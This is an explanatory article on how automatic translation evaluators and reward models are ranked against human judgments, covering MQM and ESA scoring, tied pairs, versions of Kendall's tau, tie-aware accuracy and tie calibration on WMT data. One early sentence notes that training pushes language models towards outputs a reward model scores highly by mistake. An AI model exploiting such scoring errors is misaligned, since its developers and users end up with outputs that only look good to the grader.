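# Ties, close pairs and statistical power when automatic evaluators are ranked against human judgments

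## How evaluators of text are themselves evaluated

An automatic evaluator is a program that judges text, most often text that another program wrote. It either reads one output, usually along with the input that prompted it, and returns a score, or compares two outputs and picks the better one. Developers rely on evaluators because human grading is slow and expensive. A team that changes its translation system or chatbot every few days cannot pay people to grade thousands of outputs each time.

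Metrics are the oldest kind of evaluator. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation, and chrF counts shared character sequences. Newer metrics such as COMET-22 and Metric-X are neural networks trained on human ratings to predict a score. Reward models are also trained on human judgments, typically choices between two responses, and developers use their scores to train language models. A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade text. GEMBA, an early judge for translation, prompts GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for a quality score without giving any examples. These kinds overlap because some translation teams now train their systems to score well on a metric, using the metric as a reward model.

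All of these programs stand in for human readers, but doing well at one task does not mean doing well at another. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 evaluators. GPT-4.1 ranked first at telling better translation systems from worse ones but eighteenth at grading single passages, where chrF ranked second. Yet chrF was nearly useless for finding catastrophic translations. In English–Serbian, where some systems wrote in the wrong script, its F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) was 17%, compared with 74% for the best automatic evaluator and 86% for a second human rater.

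Evaluators can also be less reliable when the systems they score have been optimised against a metric. COMET-22's agreement with human raters on whole systems rose from 0.71 to 0.77 when the organisers kept only translation systems that developers were unlikely to have tuned on a metric. This problem is constant for reward models, because training pushes the language model towards whatever scores highly, including outputs that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

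Researchers test evaluators against human judgments, which is called meta-evaluation. They collect a gold set of outputs with human labels, run each evaluator on the same outputs, and summarize the agreement between its scores and the labels with a single statistic, the meta-metric. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, point out that nobody has clearly defined what it means to imitate human raters best, so the ranking of evaluators depends on the meta-metric. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared evaluators since 2007 and has repeatedly changed the statistics it uses. Its yearly shared tasks, in which research teams submit evaluators to a common test, supply most of the evidence on ties and close pairs.

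### How people score a translation

WMT's gold sets come mainly from two annotation schemes. In one, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator reads each segment in the context of its document and marks every error with a category and a severity. A minor error usually adds 1 point to the segment's score and a major error adds 5. These weights come from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), which also gives 0.1 points to a minor punctuation error and 25 to a segment too garbled to annotate. It caps errors at five per segment, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). WMT often writes the points as negative numbers, so that higher scores are better.

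Freitag and colleagues fixed minor errors at 1 point, tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors, and resampled the data to see how the ranking of systems changed. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and separating the systems. MQM gave very different results from WMT's original 2020 ratings. One human translation of the English–German test set, for example, moved from last of ten to third.

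Error Span Annotation (ESA) is cheaper than MQM. The rater marks where each error occurs and whether it is minor or major, but not its category, and then scores the segment from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on English–German output from 12 systems and one human translator (78 pairs). ESA put 94.9% of the pairs in the same order as WMT's own MQM ratings, the same percentage as a second MQM campaign, and it needed no MQM specialists. In 2025 WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 language pairs. For the 2026 edition, due to meet in late October, WMT (2026) has moved to a contrastive form of ESA in which the rater sees three translations of the same text at once.

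### From scores to pairs

Suppose $N$ systems each translate the same $M$ inputs. System $i$'s translation of input $j$ has a human score $h_{ij}$ and an evaluator score $m_{ij}$, and meta-evaluation compares the two $N \times M$ tables of scores. WMT calls an input a segment, which was usually a sentence in the 2022 data and has been a longer passage since 2025. The 2022 English–German data (WMT22) had 14 systems and roughly 1,300 segments, or about 18,000 translations.

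At the system level, researchers average each system's scores over all $M$ inputs and compare the $N$ averages. Developers usually want this comparison because it addresses which of two systems is better. Fourteen systems give only 91 pairs ($14 \times 13 / 2$), and averaging over a thousand scores makes exact ties rare.

The segment level keeps the individual scores. It matters wherever an evaluator has to choose among several candidate outputs for one input. There are three ways to form the pairs, which Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, set out:

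- No grouping pools all $N \times M$ translations and compares every one with every other.
- Group-by-item compares only translations of the same input, computes the agreement for each input, and averages over the $M$ inputs: $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathrm{Corr}(\{(h_{ij}, m_{ij})\}_{i=1}^{N})$, where Corr is whatever measure of agreement the researcher has picked.
- Group-by-system compares translations by the same system across different inputs and averages over the $N$ systems.

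When a pair contains translations of different source texts, the difficulty of the source is a confound. Short, plain sentences tend to be translated better than complicated ones, so an evaluator could order many pairs correctly by recognising difficult source text, without looking at the translations. WMT includes deliberately handicapped evaluators, called sentinel metrics, to expose such shortcuts. Grouping by item removes this shortcut by pairing only translations of the same source. WMT's segment-level ranking in 2025 used this grouping.

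The grouping also changes which evaluator ranks first. On the WMT22 English–German data, with one version of the rank correlation Kendall's tau, COMET-22 ranked first of 18 evaluators without grouping and fifth when scores were grouped by item. The GPT-4 version of GEMBA rose from fourth to first.

### Five things that can happen to a pair

For any pair of outputs, the human scores either differ or tie, and so do the evaluator's scores. When both differ, they can agree or disagree on which output is better, so there are five possible outcomes. For example, five translations of one sentence might have human MQM scores of 0, 0, 0, −1 and −5, and evaluator scores of 90, 90, 85, 85 and 88. These translations form ten pairs.

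| Outcome | Symbol | Human scores | Evaluator scores | Pairs in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant | $C$ | differ | differ, same order | 4 |
| Discordant | $D$ | differ | differ, opposite order | 2 |
| Tied only by the humans | $T_h$ | equal | differ | 2 |
| Tied only by the evaluator | $T_m$ | differ | equal | 1 |
| Tied by both | $T_{hm}$ | equal | equal | 1 |

Concordant pairs are plainly right and discordant pairs plainly wrong. The other three rows are where meta-metrics disagree, and in real data they hold a large share of the pairs. Deutsch and colleagues counted the human ties in the MQM ratings of WMT22:

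| Pairs formed | English–German pairs | Tied, English–German | Tied, Chinese–English | Tied, English–Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 169 million | 34% | 26% | 22% |
| By item | 120,000 | 53% | 42% | 44% |
| By system | 12 million | 35% | 26% | 23% |

Grouping by item removes the confound of source difficulty but raises the share of ties, probably because several systems translate an easy sentence equally well. In most tied pairs, the raters found no errors in either translation. With grouping by item, these error-free pairs make up 40% of all English–German pairs, 32% of Chinese–English and 29% of English–Russian, or between two thirds and three quarters of the ties.

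These tie rates come from MQM ratings in 2022, and the WMT25 results imply a lower rate. A sentinel metric that is given only the source scores every translation of an input the same, so in a by-item comparison that credits correct ties, it is right on exactly the pairs that the humans tied. Its average accuracy over the 14 language pairs with reference translations was 19%. By then, most raters scored from 0 to 100, and the organisers had picked harder texts and sent raters only the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most.

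### Why human scores tie

Two outputs can tie because they are equally good, but the share of error-free pairs overstates how often two translations are truly equal. "Error-free" means only that the raters marked no errors, and raters differ widely in how many they mark. When Kocmi and colleagues repeated the MQM annotation on a sample of WMT's 2023 English–German translations, their raters marked 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's raters had marked 3.37 on the same material, a gap they attribute mainly to the different groups of annotators. Less strict raters give more perfect scores, which produces more ties. Recognising error-free output still has practical value, and WMT (2026) has added a task in which evaluators must pick out the segments that people can publish without further work.

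A coarse scale also produces ties. Under MQM, a translation with one major error and a translation with five minor ones both lose 5 points, although few readers would find them interchangeable. Some annotators get finer scores by dividing the MQM points by the length of the translation. Deutsch and colleagues report that this change reduced the share of tied English–Russian pairs in WMT22 from 44% to 37%. Pairs of error-free translations stay tied under either formula and account for 29 percentage points of both figures, so dividing by length broke about half of the other ties. The finer scores are not necessarily more informative, because two translations with one minor error each now get different scores merely because one is a word longer.

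The last source is raters who cannot tell which output is better. On a scale with few steps, they tend to give both the same score. On a scale of 0 to 100, they may give one 78 and the other 82, which turns the tie into a small, meaningless difference. Repeated ratings give an idea of the size of this effect. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored English–Japanese translations twice. Two raters of the same translation differed by 13 to 20 points on average, depending on the set-up, and a rater who scored the same translation again differed from their earlier score by 5 to 14 points. The protocol allows scores only in steps of 5, which removes distinctions too fine for raters to make reliably and brings back some exact ties.

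The right way to treat a tie depends on its cause, which a gold set does not record. If the two translations are equally good, an evaluator that separates them is wrong. If the rating scale was too coarse to show a difference, the evaluator may be right to separate them. If the raters could not tell which translation was better, the labels cannot show whether the evaluator is right.

### Evaluators that tie and evaluators that do not

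Evaluators differ even more than human raters in how often they tie, mainly because of the form of their output. Human raters tied 53% of the by-item English–German pairs in WMT22. COMET-22 tied 1.3% and Metric-X 0.7%, because both return decimal numbers and two different translations almost never receive the same one. The GPT-4 version of GEMBA, which draws its scores from a small set of values, tied 69.6%. MaTESe, which predicts errors and adds up their severities much as MQM does, tied 71.9%.

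The evaluators date from 2022 and 2023, so their exact tie rates are a poor guide to current models, but the difference in output format remains. WMT's planned baselines for 2026 still include both COMET-22 and prompted general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Terra, and any judge that scores in round numbers will often produce ties.

### What can change the ranking

Researchers make three choices when they turn the two tables of scores into a ranking of evaluators, and each can change the order. One is the tie rule. In the five-translation example, the evaluator is right on 4 of 6 pairs (67%) if the researcher discards every tie, on 4 of 7 (57%) if the researcher discards only the human ties and counts the evaluator's own tie as an error, and on 5 of 10 (50%) if the researcher keeps all pairs and counts a joint tie as correct. A rule that penalizes evaluator ties lowers GEMBA's score but barely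 affects COMET-22's, regardless of the quality of their judgments.

Another choice is which pairs to keep. This depends partly on how the pairs are grouped, which mattered when COMET-22 and GEMBA swapped places. It also depends on whether pairs are filtered by the size of the human difference. In some earlier years, WMT kept only pairs whose human scores were far apart, because it did not trust the order of the others. Such a filter makes the labels more reliable but removes the close decisions that developers of good systems most need help with.

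The amount of data also affects how evaluators rank. With 91 system pairs, judging one more pair correctly raises an evaluator's share of correct pairs by 1.1 percentage points. Kocmi and colleagues note that some systems are too similar to tell apart with a sample of ordinary size. When Thompson and colleagues randomly removed translation systems from the WMT22 and WMT23 data, the ranking of evaluators changed. Removing segments instead increased the uncertainty around each evaluator's score.

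## How rank correlations count tied pairs

WMT has mostly ranked evaluators at the segment level with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938. Tau is the number of pairs an evaluator orders correctly minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by a count of pairs. It is 1 if the evaluator and the humans agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if the evaluator guesses at random. Unlike Pearson-type correlations, tau depends only on the order within each pair, not on the size of the score difference.

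Without ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant, and there is only one way to calculate tau. With ties, the researcher has to decide whether to count a tied pair in the numerator, the denominator, both or neither. Deutsch and colleagues compare six versions of tau that treat ties differently. In the table, $C$, $D$, $T_h$, $T_m$ and $T_{hm}$ are the five pair outcomes defined earlier, $n$ is the number of outputs, and $k$ is the number of distinct human scores or distinct evaluator scores, whichever is smaller. A number in a subscript gives the year WMT introduced that version.

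| Version | Formula | Years in use at WMT |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau_a$ | $(C-D)/(C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm})$ | none |
| $\tau_b$ | $(C-D)/\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}$ | 2021–2022 |
| $\tau_c$ | $2(C-D)/\left(n^2\,\frac{k-1}{k}\right)$ | none |
| $\tau_{10}$ | $(C-D-T_m)/(C+D+T_m)$ | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 |
| $\tau_{13}$ | $(C-D)/(C+D)$ | 2013 |
| $\tau_{14}$ | $(C-D)/(C+D+T_m)$ | 2014–2016 |

### Three general-purpose versions

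Kendall's original $\tau_a$ divides by the total number of pairs, tied or not. Ties therefore pull it towards 0, and if the humans tied any pairs, even an evaluator that reproduces their scores exactly gets less than 1.

Kendall published $\tau_b$ in 1945 to correct this. The two factors under its square root are the number of pairs that the evaluator separates, $C+D+T_h$, and the number that the humans separate, $C+D+T_m$. An evaluator scores 1 if it ties exactly the same pairs as the humans and orders the rest the same way.

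Stuart's $\tau_c$, from 1953, serves the same purpose but adjusts for the number of distinct scores. Deutsch and colleagues give its formula without the factor of 2. The factor is needed because $\tau_c$ equals $\tau_a$ when there are no ties, according to the documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, and without the 2 it would be half as large. Omitting the 2 would not change a ranking of evaluators, but it would change the values in the example below.

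### WMT's rules for tied pairs

In the years when WMT wrote its own versions, its raters ranked five translations of the same sentence, with ties allowed, rather than scoring them. The organisers split each ranking into ten pairs. Evaluators returned scores on much finer scales. The 2010 version leaves out every pair that the humans tied. According to Deutsch and colleagues, the organisers did not want to penalise an evaluator for a small score difference between two such translations. The 2013 and 2014 versions also leave out these pairs, and the three versions differ only in how they treat $T_m$, the pairs that the humans separated and the evaluator tied.

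The 2010 rule counts such a tie as an error, just like a reversed pair. In *Results of the WMT13 Metrics Shared Task*, Macháček and Bojar (2013) thought an evaluator deserved a smaller penalty for giving two translations equal scores than for strongly disagreeing with the raters, so they dropped evaluator ties from the calculation as well.

The change lasted one year. Macháček and Bojar (2014) concluded in *Results of the WMT14 Metrics Shared Task* that it had been a mistake, because an evaluator could raise its score by declaring ties on difficult pairs. Their new rule put evaluator ties back into the denominator without subtracting them from the numerator. In 2017 WMT returned to the 2010 rule. By then WMT kept only pairs with a large difference between the human scores, so there were no human ties to count.

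These rules can change a correlation substantially, as a made-up example shows. Suppose humans separate all 100 pairs in a test, of which 50 are easy and 50 are hard. An evaluator orders 45 of the easy pairs correctly and guesses on the hard ones, getting 25 right. With 70 pairs right and 30 wrong, $\tau_b$ and the three WMT versions all equal 0.40. Now suppose the evaluator ties the hard pairs instead of guessing. Its scores contain no more information about quality than before, but $\tau_{13}$ doubles to 0.80 and $\tau_{10}$ falls to −0.10. $\tau_{14}$ stays at 0.40 because a tie adds as much to it as a random guess does on average.

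$\tau_b$ rises to 0.57 because the tied pairs drop out of only one of the two factors in its denominator. When WMT adopted $\tau_b$ in 2021, it therefore reopened part of the loophole that the 2014 rule had closed.

### Six outputs counted by hand

None of the six versions gives an evaluator direct credit for tying a pair that the humans also tied. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the consequences with six outputs and two imaginary evaluators:

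- Human scores: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2
- Evaluator 1: 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1
- Evaluator 2: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

Evaluator 1 reproduces the human scores except that it swaps the last two outputs. Evaluator 2 gives every output a different score, although the humans saw no difference among the first four. Six outputs form 15 pairs, which fall into three groups:

- The first four outputs form 6 pairs with one another, and the humans tied all of them. Evaluator 1 ties them too ($T_{hm}=6$), while Evaluator 2 separates them ($T_h=6$).
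- There are 8 pairs that combine one of the first four outputs with one of the last two. The humans scored the later output higher in each, and both evaluators agree (8 concordant pairs each).
- The last pair consists of the fifth and sixth outputs. The humans scored the sixth higher. Evaluator 1 has them the wrong way round ($D=1$), and Evaluator 2 has them right, which brings its concordant pairs to 9.

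Evaluator 1 is thus wrong on 1 of the 15 pairs and Evaluator 2 on 6. The next table gives all six versions of tau for both evaluators and for one that copies the human scores exactly ($C=9$, $T_{hm}=6$).

| Version | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau_a$ | 7/15 = 0.47 | 9/15 = 0.60 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| $\tau_b$ | $7/\sqrt{9 \times 9}$ = 0.78 | $9/\sqrt{15 \times 9}$ = 0.77 | $9/\sqrt{9 \times 9}$ = 1.00 |
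| $\tau_c$ | 14/24 = 0.58 | 18/24 = 0.75 | 18/24 = 0.75 |
| $\tau_{10}$, $\tau_{13}$, $\tau_{14}$ | 7/9 = 0.78 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 9/9 = 1.00 |

Evaluator 2 scores higher on five of the six versions, and the two evaluators are practically equal on $\tau_b$. The three WMT versions exclude human ties, so they leave out the 6 pairs that Evaluator 2 gets wrong. $\tau_a$ and $\tau_c$ include those pairs in the denominator, but a pair tied by both the humans and the evaluator affects them in the same way as a pair tied only by the humans. Only $\tau_b$ distinguishes Evaluator 2 from an exact copy of the human scores. Even so, its penalty for breaking six human ties is about as large as its penalty for swapping a single pair.

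The WMT versions of the rank correlation ignore pairs that humans tied. This is a minor flaw when a gold set has few human ties, but in the WMT22 English–German data it excludes 53% of the by-item pairs.

### What happened to evaluators that tie often

The effect on real rankings is large. The table shows Deutsch and colleagues' by-item results for English–German in WMT22, with each evaluator's rank among 18 in brackets. The last row is an artificial evaluator that gives every translation the same score.

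| Evaluator | $\tau_b$ | $\tau_{10}$ | $\tau_{13}$ | $\tau_{14}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 0.385 (3) | 0.384 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 0.258 (5) | 0.366 (2) | 0.371 (5) | 0.370 (2) |
| MaTESe | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) | 0.391 (2) | 0.171 (13) |
| GEMBA (GPT-4) | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) | 0.487 (1) | 0.237 (10) |
| Constant score | 0.000 (17) | −1.000 (18) | 0.000 (17) | 0.000 (17) |

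Metric-X and COMET-22 almost never tie, and their three WMT values are nearly the same. MaTESe and GEMBA tie often, and they rank at the top or near the bottom depending on the formula.

Under $\tau_{10}$, predicting a tie never improves an evaluator's score. The formula ignores the pair if the humans also tied it, and otherwise counts it as reversed. The constant evaluator therefore gets −1, the same value as an evaluator that reverses every human preference. Another entry, REUSE, ranked 13th under $\tau_{10}$, two places above the GPT-4 version of GEMBA, even though it orders pairs slightly worse than chance ($\tau_{13}$ of −0.093).

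Developers could have avoided this penalty without improving their evaluator, by breaking its ties at random. When Deutsch and colleagues did this to all of MaTESe's ties, its $\tau_{10}$ rose from −0.459 to about 0.15. The GPT-3.5 version of GEMBA rose from −0.344 to about the same level, while COMET-22, which had few ties to break, gained only about 0.005. Random tie-breaking turns roughly half of the ties into concordant pairs and the rest into discordant pairs, which $\tau_{10}$ penalizes no more than ties. On average, the numerator of $\tau_{10}$ goes from $C-D-T_m$ to $C-D$, which turns the formula into $\tau_{14}$. MaTESe's $\tau_{14}$ is 0.171, close to the $\tau_{10}$ of about 0.15 it reached with random tie-breaking.

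The same pattern appears in English–Russian, where GEMBA with GPT-4 ranked first of 17 under $\tau_b$ and 13th under $\tau_{10}$. Deutsch and colleagues repeated the English–Russian analysis with MQM points divided by translation length, which reduces human ties. Evaluators that tie often still had an advantage under $\tau_b$ and a disadvantage under $\tau_{10}$.

### Inputs that drop out of the average

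Part of the advantage of tying under $\tau_b$ comes from how researchers average over inputs. With grouping by item, each $\tau_b$ in the English–German data covers only about 14 translations. If the evaluator gives all 14 the same score, it separates no pairs, so $C+D+T_h$ is zero and $\tau_b$ is zero divided by zero, which software reports as NaN ("not a number"). The same happens when the humans give all 14 the same score. Researchers leave such inputs out and average over the rest.

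If the humans give every translation of an input the same score, that input drops out of the average for all evaluators. If only one evaluator does so, the input drops out for that evaluator alone, so an evaluator that does this often is averaged over fewer inputs. The missing inputs tend to be the hardest to rank correctly, because an evaluator is most likely to score all the translations equally when they are close in quality.

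Suppose there are two inputs with three translations each. On the first, an evaluator's scores are 90, 80 and 60, in the same order as the human scores, so $\tau_b$ is 1. On the second, its scores are 80.3, 80.1 and 80.4, but the humans rated the first translation best and the third worst. One pair is concordant and two are discordant, so $\tau_b$ is −0.33 and the average over the two inputs is 0.33. Rounding the evaluator's scores to whole numbers doesn't change the first input, but it makes all three scores on the second 80. The second input then has no defined $\tau_b$ and drops out of the average, which rises to 1.

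Deutsch and colleagues tried this with Metric-X. They divided its range of scores into buckets of equal width and replaced each score with its bucket number, so that close scores became ties. With few buckets, many inputs dropped out and the average $\tau_b$ over the rest rose far above its original value. Any WMT22 participant could have used this trick, because the ranking did not depend on how many inputs each average covered.

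The problem can distort a comparison even when nobody cheats. In the English–German results, MaTESe's average $\tau_b$ of 0.281 put it ahead of Metric-X, with 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered 773 inputs and Metric-X's covered 1,133. When Deutsch and colleagues compared the two on the same 773 inputs, Metric-X led by 0.296 to 0.281. Metric-X must therefore have averaged only about 0.21 on the other 360 inputs. These were harder than the rest, and MaTESe's average excluded them because MaTESe gave all the translations of each one the same score.

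Dropped inputs may also explain part of GEMBA's rise from fourth to first place when researchers switched from no grouping to grouping by item. Both rankings used $\tau_b$, but without grouping it is calculated once over all translations, so no inputs can drop out.

Deutsch and colleagues reject counting an undefined correlation as 0 instead of leaving it out, because this penalises an evaluator for giving equal scores to translations that the humans also scored equally, or nearly so. Using Pearson's or Spearman's coefficient doesn't avoid the problem, as both are also undefined when either the evaluator's scores or the humans' scores are all equal.

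### Giving credit for correct ties

Deutsch and colleagues propose to treat the evaluator as a classifier with three possible answers for each pair: the first output is better, the second is better, or they are tied. Their measure is the share of pairs with the correct answer:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

The "eq" stands for equality. A version on tau's scale from −1 to 1, written $\tau_{eq}$, adds a point for each correct answer ($C$ or $T_{hm}$), subtracts one for each wrong answer ($D$, $T_h$ or $T_m$), and divides the result by the number of pairs. This simplifies to:

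$$\tau_{eq} = 2\,\mathrm{acc}_{eq} - 1$$

Accuracy is a linear function of $\tau_{eq}$, so the two measures always rank evaluators in the same order. Deutsch and colleagues prefer accuracy because it is easier to explain and resembles the pairwise accuracy that WMT already used for whole systems. In the six-output example, Evaluator 1 gets 14 of 15 pairs right (0.93) and Evaluator 2 gets 9 of 15 (0.60), while an exact copy of the human scores gets 1. Their $\tau_{eq}$ scores are 0.87 for Evaluator 1 and 0.20 for Evaluator 2. Both measures are always defined, so every input counts for every evaluator.

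WMT had considered a similar rule in 2014, when Macháček and Bojar discussed a version of tau that adds a point when the humans and the evaluator both tie a pair, subtracts one when they rank it in opposite orders, and gives 0 when only one of them ties it. They rejected it because an evaluator that declared a tie whenever the better translation was unclear would lose nothing and often be right. Under this rule, an evaluator that gave every translation the same score would have been among the best in the 2013 competition.

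This objection applies to $\mathrm{acc}_{eq}$ too. On the WMT22 English–German data, the constant evaluator scores 0.534, the share of pairs that the humans tied. It ranks fourth of 18, well ahead of Metric-X and COMET-22 (both 0.325). An evaluator that never ties could score at most 0.466, because the humans had a preference in only 46.6% of the pairs.

The size of the problem depends on how often the humans tie. If they tie a share $p$ of pairs, an evaluator with no information is right with probability $p$ when it declares a tie and $(1-p)/2$ when it guesses an order. Declaring a tie is therefore the better choice whenever $p$ is above one third. In the by-item English–German data, declaring a tie is right 53% of the time, compared with 23% for guessing an order. At the 19% tie rate implied by the WMT25 results, guessing is right about 40% of the time and declaring a tie only 19%.

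The same reversal appears within the WMT22 data. In English–Russian, GEMBA with GPT-4 has the highest $\mathrm{acc}_{eq}$ of 17 evaluators when translations are grouped by item and humans tie 44% of pairs. It ranks 11th without grouping, when humans tie 22% of pairs.

For this reason, $\mathrm{acc}_{eq}$ needs a threshold below which a difference in an evaluator's scores counts as a tie. With that threshold, the constant evaluator drops to last place on the English–German data.

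A single accuracy figure also doesn't show what kind of mistakes an evaluator makes, so Deutsch and colleagues define precision and recall separately for ties and for correct order. Precision is the share of the evaluator's answers that are right. Recall is the share of the human answers that the evaluator reproduces. The percentages below are for by-item pairs in English–German and are calculated from the published tie rates, $\tau_a$, and $\mathrm{acc}_{eq}$, which together determine all five pair counts.

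| Measure | Formula | COMET-22 | GEMBA (GPT-4) | MaTESe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie precision | $T_{hm}/(T_{hm}+T_m)$ | 80–95% | 60% | 62% |
| Tie recall | $T_{hm}/(T_{hm}+T_h)$ | 2% | 79% | 83% |
| Order precision | $C/(C+D+T_h)$ | 32% | 49% | 49% |
| Order recall | $C/(C+D+T_m)$ | 67% | 32% | 29% |

COMET-22's tie precision is given as a range because the metric ties so few pairs that rounding in the published figures affects the result. Its order precision is low, at 32%, mostly because it separated pairs that the humans tied, often perhaps by a tiny amount. Where the humans had a preference, COMET-22 matched it in 67% of pairs, about twice as often as GEMBA or MaTESe.

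Which evaluator is more useful depends on the task. Order recall matters most for a program that must always pick one of two candidate translations, because ranking one of two equally good translations above the other does no harm. Someone who wants to act only on real differences, for instance by sending the worse translation back for correction, needs high order precision, and GEMBA and MaTESe do better on that measure.

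Organisers still do not agree on a single statistic. In 2026 IWSLT, a yearly conference on spoken language translation, held a competition for evaluators that score translated speech without a reference translation. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* lists $\tau_b$ as its measure for segments and soft pairwise accuracy as its measure for whole systems. The segment-level measure is intended to show how well an evaluator picks the best translation of a given source. The competition's human scores are finer than MQM's (one example is 71.5), so $\tau_b$ should mishandle fewer human ties. An evaluator with only a few possible scores could still tie all the translations of one source, which would leave $\tau_b$ undefined for that source. Unless the organisers fill in the missing value, that evaluator's average will again cover fewer inputs than its competitors'.

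## How tie calibration turns small score differences into ties

$\mathrm{acc}_{eq}$ gives credit for correct ties, which puts evaluators with continuous scores at a disadvantage. Suppose an evaluator scores two equally good translations 0.8713 and 0.8709. The difference is negligible, but $\mathrm{acc}_{eq}$ counts the pair as an error because the scores are not identical. COMET-22 almost never ties, so it was bound to be wrong on more than half of the WMT22 English–German pairs, however well it ordered the rest.

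Deutsch and colleagues correct for this with tie calibration. They choose a threshold $\epsilon$ and count a pair as tied if the evaluator's two scores differ by no more than $\epsilon$. Each evaluator needs its own threshold because the scales differ. A difference of 0.5 is negligible on a scale from 0 to 100 but large on a scale from 0 to 1. For each evaluator, they use the threshold that gives the highest accuracy, and they write that accuracy as $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$.

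### Finding the threshold

Raising $\epsilon$ changes the result only when it reaches one of the score differences in the data, so the search can skip all other values. It works as follows:

1. List the difference between the evaluator's two scores for every pair, along with the human verdict on that pair.
2. Sort the list from the smallest difference to the largest.
3. Start with $\epsilon = 0$, so that only identical scores tie, and count the correct pairs.
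4. Raise $\epsilon$ to the next difference on the list, which turns the pairs with that difference into ties, and update the count.
5. Continue to the end of the list and keep the $\epsilon$ with the highest count.

In step 4, a pair that the humans tied goes from wrong to right, and a pair that the evaluator ordered correctly goes from right to wrong. A pair in the wrong order stays wrong, because the humans did not tie it. Raising $\epsilon$ therefore increases the number of pairs the evaluator gets right as long as the newly tied pairs include more human ties than correctly ordered pairs.

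With $n$ outputs there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and sorting them takes on the order of $n^2 \log n$ steps. Updating the count adds only one step per pair, whereas recounting all pairs for every candidate threshold would take about $n^4$ steps. Grouping by item leaves far fewer pairs, so the search is much faster. When there are too many pairs to list, researchers can run the search on a random sample of them.

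Descriptions of the method differ on whether a difference of exactly $\epsilon$ counts as a tie. The rule above counts it as one, following *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024). *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) counts only differences smaller than $\epsilon$ as ties. Read literally, that version would not count two identical scores as a tie when $\epsilon = 0$.

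### Four translations worked by hand

Suppose four translations of one sentence, A to D, have human scores of 0, 0, −1 and −5 and evaluator scores of 0.91, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.60. The humans tied A and B, and the evaluator orders the other five pairs correctly.

| Threshold $\epsilon$ | Newly tied pair | Human verdict | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | – | 5 of 6 |
| 0.01 | A and B | tied | 6 of 6 |
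| 0.04 | B and C | B better | 5 of 6 |
| 0.05 | A and C | A better | 4 of 6 |
| 0.26 | C and D | C better | 3 of 6 |
| 0.30 | B and D | B better | 2 of 6 |
| 0.31 | A and D | A better | 1 of 6 |

The best threshold is 0.01, and $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$ is 1.

The row for 0.04 shows that these ties are not transitive. A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C because their scores differ by 0.05. This is not a problem for $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$, which treats each pair separately, but it means that a threshold cannot sort outputs into groups of equal quality. Rounding the scores would produce such groups, but it would also separate some scores that are almost equal, such as 0.849 and 0.851 when rounded to one decimal place.

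### The human tie rate as a floor

In the last row of the table, every pair is tied, so the evaluator is right only on the pair that the humans tied. Because the search always includes this option, an evaluator's $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$ cannot fall below the share of pairs that the humans tied, even if its scores are useless.

On the WMT22 English–German data, this floor is 0.534, the score of the constant evaluator, which rates every translation the same. The best evaluator reached 0.605, only 7 percentage points higher. Metric-X and COMET-22 both had 0.325 before calibration, so they must have gained at least 21 points. Calibration guarantees that no evaluator can rank below the constant evaluator, so the constant evaluator's drop to last place is not evidence that calibration ranks the real evaluators correctly.

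Calibration also removed the extreme swings in rank of MaTESe and the GPT-4 version of GEMBA, which had ranked at the top under $\tau_b$ and near the bottom under $\tau_{10}$. Based on the pair counts in the previous section, accuracy before calibration was about 0.57 for GEMBA and 0.58 for MaTESe. Calibration cannot lower an accuracy, because $\epsilon = 0$ is allowed, so both evaluators finished within about 0.04 of the best score.

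The floor can make weak evaluators look better than they are. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) lists an $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$ of 0.431 for both BLEU and chrF on the WMT24 English–German data. An evaluator given only the source text scored 0.429. BLEU and chrF probably reached their best accuracy with thresholds so large that almost every pair was tied. A reader unaware of the floor might think the two metrics order 43% of pairs correctly.

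### How well a threshold carries over to new data

If the threshold $\epsilon$ stayed the same from one data set to the next, developers could use it outside meta-evaluation and treat any smaller score difference as too small to matter. Deutsch and colleagues tested this by choosing $\epsilon$ on the WMT21 data and applying it to WMT22. The threshold carried over well for English–German but badly for Chinese–English.

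The best $\epsilon$ depends on how often the humans tie. This rate ranged from 15% to 53% across the WMT test sets that Perrella and colleagues examined, and it can change a lot from one year to the next even for a single language pair. The floor for English–German was 0.534 in 2022, 0.231 in 2023 and 0.429 in 2024. In 2023 the English–German segments were whole paragraphs, which gave raters more chances to find an error and so made ties less likely.

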